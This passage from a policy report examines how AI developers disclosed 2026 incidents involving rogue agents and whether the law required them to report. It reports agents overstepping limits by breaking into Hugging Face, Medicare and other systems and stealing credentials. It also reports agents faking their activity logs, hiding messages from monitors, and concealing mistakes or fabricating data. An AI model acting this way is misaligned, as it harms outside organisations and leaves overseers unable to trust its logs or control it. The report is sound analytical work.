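OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July.

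That was prompt, and Hugging Face's announcement probably helped, because OpenAI's staff already knew about the attack when they found the credentials. The announcement was useful even though it lacked the most important fact, the identity of the attacker.

OpenAI was much slower to recognise the earlier warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to one of the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier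 response, and that its incident response leaders hadn't realised how significant the communication between agents was.

OpenAI notified JFrog within a day, so it could move fast when it saw a familiar kind of problem. The server takeover was also a near miss, but a report on it would have given a regulator only five days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, which is probably too little time to do much. A report on the May signals would have given the regulator more than six weeks.

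The announcement of 21 July left many questions unanswered. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days later, and that the company promised a technical report after its review. IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that on 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence.

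OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement, alongside a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also allowed an outside investigation. The technical report gives a nearly day-by-day account and discloses that the agents had also used other companies' services. It names some of these companies but identifies one only as "Organization 1".

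### Australian government websites

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account at length.

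Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament. The model entered the site early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later.

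They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't learn of the incident until nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's roundup of press reports, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

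The public therefore learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered what its model had done, which took up to 54 days. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to email Services Australia, and Albanese announced the breach 14 days after that. If OpenAI had emailed on the day it recorded the incident, Services Australia would still have heard almost eight weeks after the breach.

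The email also told Services Australia that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Staff who relied on the email might have delayed changing passwords that needed changing immediately.

The same review had found activity at three other Australian bodies by mid-August. OpenAI informed the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Victoria, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to download survey totals. At the crime bureau, a model had retrieved system settings and logs through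 a public map.

OpenAI said the activity at the health institute fell below its disclosure thresholds because what the agents downloaded seemed to be public. But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, and its security staff would presumably have wanted to know that. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI didn't explain in its statement what the thresholds were.

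There is still some dispute about how serious the Medicare breach was. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the website and found that it had let guests request statistics without logging in, so some of the access may have been open to any visitor. But The Record published its analysis before OpenAI's statement and didn't address the commands and credentials that OpenAI later described. By early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the activity logs that might settle the question.

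The table compares the Australian cases with Hugging Face. The Services Australia row uses Australian time, which puts the breach 83 days before OpenAI's email. Some press reports give 84 days because they count from 18 June, the American date of the breach.

| Affected party | Event | Detection by OpenAI | Notice to affected party | Notice to a government | Publication | Detection to notice | Event to publication |
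|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 20 July | Local police, from Hugging Face before it knew the source; EU AI Office, from OpenAI (no date given) | 16 July by Hugging Face, without naming the attacker; 21 July by OpenAI | 1 day after the alert | 3 days (Hugging Face) or 8 days (OpenAI) after the intrusion ended |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Same email; prime minister's office nine days later | 24 September, by the prime minister | At least 29 days | 97 days |
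| Victorian Department of Health | June | Mid-August | 10 September | Same notice | Named by OpenAI on 28 September | About 4 weeks | 3 to 4 months |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | June | Mid-August | 18 September | Same notice | Named by OpenAI on 28 September | About 5 weeks | 3 to 4 months |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June | Mid-August | 24 September | Same notice | Named by OpenAI on 28 September | Nearly 6 weeks | 3 to 4 months |

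Fischer and Presta are the source for OpenAI's report to the AI Office. Whether the law required that report is a separate question.

These cases are a small and probably unusual sample. By 6 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The best-known cases are those where the affected party was willing to speak publicly. A small company that received a similar email might prefer to keep quiet, and its case could have gone better or worse than Australia's.

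### A German wiki, Google and Anthropic

In another incident, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI treated this as an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, so it didn't follow the security-incident procedure it had used for the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's legal team hadn't discouraged an investigation.

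Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Those two months cover only the delay in telling the public. The three companies needed to know much more urgently, and a developer could in principle tell them at once without telling anyone else.

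Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Another incident, not counted among the four, occurred in July while the UK AI Security Institute was testing a Claude model. The institute published its own investigation in October, so the public could read accounts of that incident from both the developer and the organisation that ran the test.

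Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. That may reflect peer pressure, or the attack may have prompted other developers to search their own records. OpenAI found the Australian incidents through such a search. These searches can uncover several old incidents at once, and the delay in disclosing them then depends heavily on when the developer decided to look. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company hadn't found any unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked".

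### Reasons for delay

OpenAI delayed disclosure in Australia mainly because it wanted to finish investigating first. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the affected parties. He no longer defended waiting, and said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

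Developers have some reason to wait before disclosing an incident. An early notice can be wrong, and a developer that reported every suspicious trace would send many organisations looking for breaches that never happened. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, so it could have raised many false alarms this way.

But waiting didn't make the Australian notice reliable, as the conflicting statements about credentials show. It also kept Services Australia from contributing its own evidence. At Hugging Face, the two companies established the connection within a day by comparing what each had found. Kwon agreed that the Australian breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. An organisation that can't detect a breach itself depends entirely on the developer's notice, so the developer has more reason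 to hurry. In a first message, the developer could state which system the model entered and when, mark the rest as provisional, and name someone to call.

Classifying an event as a research finding is a weaker reason. The Next Web considers OpenAI's distinction real, because the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for a third party, whereas the wiki looked to the company like a research finding. A wiki full of machine-written posts is certainly less serious than stolen credentials, but OpenAI has since reclassified the more serious case. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack primarily as a security issue, and later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it.

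If similar misalignment can lead to a break-in in one case and 18,000 unwanted wiki posts in another, an incident's effect on other people is a better guide to who should be told than its cause. The wiki's operators would presumably want to know where the posts came from, however OpenAI's researchers classify them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it needs a clearer standard and has promised a reporting framework.

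The unexplained threshold that OpenAI applied to the health institute raises a similar problem. A threshold is necessary because agents visit huge numbers of websites, and nearly all visits are harmless. In its decision, OpenAI seems to have given more weight to what the agents obtained, which was public, than to what they attempted. For the institute, the failed attempts were a warning about what the next agent might try.

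The affected party can also contribute to the delay in publication. The documents tabled in parliament show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. That may be an acceptable reason to delay an announcement for a few days, since publicity before a repair can attract attackers, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the affected party.

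### What the affected parties complained about

The complaints from Australia were mostly about speed and the choice of inbox. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The Guardian reported that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman hadn't mentioned the incident. The inquiry's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

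The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* similarly found that the "initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate", though it considered OpenAI's later cooperation constructive. The government was also slow to disclose. It withheld the review's findings when it accepted the 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

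The reviewers also criticised the government's response. Its procedures worked for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early enough. This helps to explain why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had reported a website flaw through the usual channel, and the staff who read the report handled it as a website flaw. They could repair the site, but they had no reason to consider whether an AI developer had lost control of a model.

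Notifying one government agency therefore does not inform everyone in government who needs to know. The problem could recur wherever a model affects a public body, as when a model under test at Anthropic filed visa applications. The staff who run a visa website need to know which applications to delete. Officials responsible for AI policy need to know that a model under test was acting on a live government system, and an email to the website's staff does not inform them.

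Hugging Face had a different complaint. It had found the intrusion itself and OpenAI had contacted it quickly, so Delangue wanted more detail and help with defence. A deadline for notice would have done little to help him, but a technical report after 36 days would have been far too slow for Services Australia. The two cases support giving developers separate duties to send a short notice within days and a full account when the investigation is done.

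OpenAI accepted much of the criticism. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, it apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund, and said it would set up a taskforce of independent Australian experts to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. At the inquiry a week later, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

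These cases suggest a problem with the peer-practice benchmark. OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident, with notice within a day and a long technical report, could serve as an example to other developers. But when OpenAI published that report, it already had the Australian findings and had not disclosed them. Comparing developers by their best-known disclosures would have put OpenAI near the top in late August, two weeks before Services Australia heard about the findings.

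### Do investors find out?

Companies listed on American exchanges must describe their main risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies, covering five years. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in the 2024 filings. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, but mentions of cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures were growing. Many statements were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

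The study measures whether companies mention AI risks, so it can't show whether they report incidents that have already happened. A company could count towards the 43% with one sentence about how AI might harm its reputation, even if it didn't mention that its own system had failed badly that year. The data also end before the 2026 incidents, and most of the companies covered don't train frontier models.

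Even a conscientious company might leave most AI incidents out of its filings. A break-in at three outside companies could be the most important event of the year for one of them, but it may hardly affect the value of a business as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, so it might not be material under the *TSC* standard.

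## Which incidents does the law require developers to report?

Fischer and Presta point out that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in California, New York or Illinois. These states mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt. The European Union's definition is broader. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

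All of these duties are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, two months before California enacted SB 53.

### California's critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

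- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

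The injury conditions exclude many incidents. If thieves stole the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until somebody got hurt, when a warning would be much less useful. The clause on catastrophic risk is even narrower, because on its natural reading it requires harm above the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

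Legislators chose these conditions deliberately. To address opponents' concerns, they limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", among other changes listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed.

SB 53's whistleblower protections appear to use a wider definition. As quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the definition includes interference with a model's weights that leads only to property damage. Such an event would therefore count in determining which employees the law protects, even though their employer would not have to report it.

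Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. It sensibly excludes evaluations, because developers often test whether their models will deceive them by giving them the chance. For example, a developer might test a model on a fake office network where it can switch off the monitoring. The developer doesn't have to report it if the model does so. But if the same model switches off real monitoring while writing the company's software, the developer has to report it if the behaviour also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

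Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer lost control of a model that seemed likely to kill someone the next day, that wouldn't yet meet the definition, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

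The report can be very short. According to the section CounselStack reproduces, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES has to review only those from developers. The section doesn't require developers to notify organisations harmed by their models.

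### New York and Illinois

From January 2027, the RAISE Act and SB 315 will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days California allows. Fischer and Presta describe the two laws' definition of such an incident as essentially the same as California's. The two states will therefore receive reports sooner than California does, but won't learn of many more incidents.

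### The EU's serious incident

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty, which is in Article 55. The definition is in Article 3(49), which Agent Liability EU, a website on the Act, summarises. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

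- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a model's bad medical advice seriously harmed one patient, the incident could meet this definition. It would be unlikely to meet California's, because harm to one patient is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk and a chatbot giving bad advice isn't obviously out of control.

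The Code of Practice's safety chapter adds fixed reporting deadlines for signatories. It also adds a category that Article 3(49) doesn't mention: serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A suspicion is enough if it is reasonably likely that the model caused the harm.

| Regime | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
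|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Cal OES |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident, with essentially California's definition | 72 hours | Discovery of the incident | State authorities |
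| EU, AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No fixed starting point | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Same as under the Act |
| EU, Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU, Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
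| EU, Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Same | Same |

Under the Code, these are deadlines for an initial report. Signatories must then update it at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. This suits an investigation that takes weeks, as OpenAI's did. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require them to.

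All the fixed deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't speed up detection. They could still have shortened the delay in Australia if the breach there had been reportable. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. Counting from that date, the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, both well before OpenAI's email of 10 September. But neither regime would have required OpenAI to contact the Australian agency directly.

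American companies may also have to disclose some incidents under more general laws. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour doesn't expose data, affect investors or harm consumers.

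### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable in California?

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

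Three of the four clauses are easy to rule out. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's agents took a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face, and nobody was injured. The attack resembled conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk covers, but it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agents, but this didn't cause death or injury.

It is much harder to tell whether the deception clause applies. Mission Local, citing METR's independent investigation, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring.

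SB 53's exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't cover the faked logs. It applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. Mission Local describes the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exclusion sound broader than it is. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so it wanted to see attacks on the test's targets, but apparently not faked logs.

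The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Cal OES could reasonably conclude that agents trying to steal the answers to a test hadn't shown a greater risk of killing 50 people. But about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, and coordination on that scale could be very dangerous if the agents had a more harmful goal. The law doesn't specify how to measure an increase in catastrophic risk, so a developer could defend either answer.

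Snow's conclusion was therefore defensible, but the lack of injuries makes it seem more obvious than it was. He stated his conclusion more than two weeks before METR published its findings, so his office may not have known about the faked logs.

### Was it reportable in the EU?

Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition arguably didn't cover the attack, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) also doubts that the Act required a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, however, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

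The disagreement is partly about what counts as harm. The stolen credentials and data might have included personal information, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. A lawyer could also argue that compromised servers and copied code amount to serious harm to property, though that argument is weaker if Hugging Face could repair the systems quickly. The European Commission has issued guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding.

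The Act may not even cover models that escape a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent that leaves a closed test and attacks a real company doesn't clearly fit either category. It would be strange if the Act covered a planned test on the open internet but not an accidental one, since the developer has less control over the accident.

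The Code is clearer. OpenAI has signed it, and a break-in at a company's production systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so the Code's deadline for an initial report would have been 25 July. A signatory also has little reason not to report a doubtful case because, as act legal notes, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

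According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed about their incidents were insufficient and asked for more information.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

The roughly 18,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German-language wiki are much further from the legal definitions. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the case. Nobody was hurt, and the agents didn't steal model weights. The deception clause might apply if the agents used the wiki to hide their messages from OpenAI, but using an outside website as a message board isn't necessarily deceptive. Even if it were, the state would have to find a materially increased catastrophic risk.

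*AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) concludes that the wiki incident fell below the EU AI Act's threshold. That seems right, since filling a dormant website with posts is a nuisance for its owner but hardly serious harm to property. The Code's cybersecurity category requires a serious breach, and posting on a wiki might not be a breach at all.

OpenAI didn't report the wiki to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, describes another case OpenAI didn't formally report. Independent security researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw in it. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it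 couldn't confirm the allegation.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly, since it reported only what seems to be its most serious known incident. The RubyGems case also illustrates how a developer required to report only proven serious harm can leave out an attempted attack it hasn't confirmed. The Code's standard of reasonable suspicion would help when it is unclear whether a model caused a breach, but not when there was no serious breach.

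### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Before SB 53, Senator Wiener wrote SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The final text of SB 1047 supports him up to a point. Developers would have had to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways: a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, or unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight.

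The attack fits two of these descriptions well. OpenAI had asked its agents to complete a hacking test, not to break into Hugging Face, and the controls that should have kept them off the internet had failed. SB 1047 also had no injury condition and no exclusion for evaluations. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but OpenAI's models probably did.

The phrase "demonstrably increases the risk" is open to interpretation. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without increasing it, or that stealing test answers had nothing to do with mass casualties. The state could have replied that agents loose on the internet with stolen credentials are more dangerous than agents in a closed test. The state's argument seems better, so Wiener is probably right.

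SB 1047 might have mattered more for the earlier warning signs. It would have required developers to report an incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of having a reasonable belief that it had occurred. OpenAI found on 5 July that the agents had taken over an internal server. If that counted as a critical failure of controls, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A report on one agent's unauthorised internet access in late May would have given an earlier warning, but that access is less clearly a critical failure.

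Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, stresses the independent audits in SB 1047 instead. According to the California Legislature, the bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. An audit might have found the weak controls, but a company could have met the requirement with an audit later in the year, after the attack.

### Are the definitions too narrow?

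The best argument for a broader definition is in SB 53 itself, where the Legislature found that prompt reports were essential to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Emerging risks haven't caused much harm yet, so the injury conditions exclude most of them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and argues that California must ensure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

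The law is likely to produce very little of that evidence for 2026. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If no breakout qualifies as a critical safety incident, the first summary could omit all of the year's most important incidents. Newsom nevertheless mentioned AI agents' attempts to defeat security protocols in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

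Defenders of a narrow definition worry that the state would receive too many reports. Cal OES must review every report, and models often misbehave in minor ways. Even the rate Anthropic found for Mythos 5.1, below 0.01% of completions, could mean up to 10,000 cases in every 100 million. Requiring developers to report them all would make the few that matter hard to find. Developers might also look less carefully for misbehaviour if every discovery created paperwork.

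This is a good argument for having a threshold, but not for setting it at death or injury. Incidents that affect outsiders are much rarer than minor misbehaviour inside a developer's own systems. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, and a state office with a few technical staff could read a short report for each of them.

OpenAI has itself asked California for a lower threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, but exclude the wiki and most trivial misbehaviour. It would also exclude the server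 takeover of 5 July, because the server belonged to OpenAI.

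## What would a better incident-reporting standard require?

Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, OpenAI, the think tank GovAI and three American government agencies each published a design for reporting the incidents that current laws mostly miss. All the designs cover events in which nobody gets hurt. They differ over who decides whether an event counts, who is told about it, and whether the developer must report it.

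### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, three weeks after its technical report on Hugging Face. The framework defines misalignment as a model's goals or actions diverging from human intentions and values, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. This definition is very broad. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

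*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, will take longer. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

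OpenAI published its first six reports the same day. They describe what the models did and, in some cases, when and how often:

- An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source.
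- A model looked for other people's exposed credentials online, and fabricated earnings data when it couldn't get the information it wanted.
- Models twice uploaded task material to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to a public service, despite instructions to use only local files.

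Probably none of these events meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident or a serious incident, so OpenAI went well beyond what the law required. Other developers can use reports like these to look for the same behaviour in their own models.

The deadlines are less impressive. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six incidents to October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it, although Wheatley places all six within the previous six months. A six-day target doesn't help until someone flags the case. The two fixed targets also leave out many of the incidents that matter most to outsiders. If the 12-day target had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, the public would have heard about it by 28 August instead of 24 September. But the breach involved a third party, so OpenAI would probably have put it on the slower track. When OpenAI published the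 framework, it had known for about a month that its models had been active at four Australian bodies but had told only two of them.

OpenAI also decides which cases qualify. Employees who think their colleagues wrongly rejected a case can appeal to senior leadership, but the appeal stays inside the company. This is the design's main weakness, because senior leaders have the most to lose from an embarrassing report. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

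OpenAI had said before September that no clear reporting standard existed. Kai Chen, research lead on its alignment team, repeated the point to Axios, saying there was "currently no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". But OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which sets deadlines and lists what a report should contain. Chen's statement is still fair for events like the six above, since the Code requires reports only of serious incidents. It is a much weaker excuse for a break-in at another organisation, because the Code lists such break-ins as a separate category when they are serious enough.

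### The federal guidance

A month later, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test advanced agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The document defines two kinds of event.

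A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator set up to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The policies can be implicit. The incident can happen in development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

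The definition therefore depends on what the agent did to its operator's controls, whereas the definitions in the state laws depend mostly on how many people it hurt. The takeover of OpenAI's internal server on 5 July would count as a full incident, although nobody outside the company was harmed. The posts on the German wiki would probably count too, because the agencies' examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders, as well as unauthorised payments and misuse of physical machinery. Hoefer thinks the visa applications also look like a control incident. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but it found the real one when the practice form failed to load.

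The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. If someone hides malicious instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed and the hidden text as the primary cause. This distinction helps researchers who study why models misbehave on their own, but it matters much less to a company whose files the agent has deleted. A reporting law that adopted the definition would need another category for such attacks.

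Defining "significant" is a bigger difficulty. The agencies ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list a severity scale among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, two developers could give the same event very different scores.

The guidance is more specific about what should happen after an incident. Developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root causes and write an after-action report. They should also verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume work. The Hugging Face attack shows why these requirements matter, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after it discovered the server takeover.

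The guidance's last three practices cover all three channels of disclosure: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Developers should also set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them. A company would then know where to ask if, like Hugging Face on 16 July, it knew that an agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

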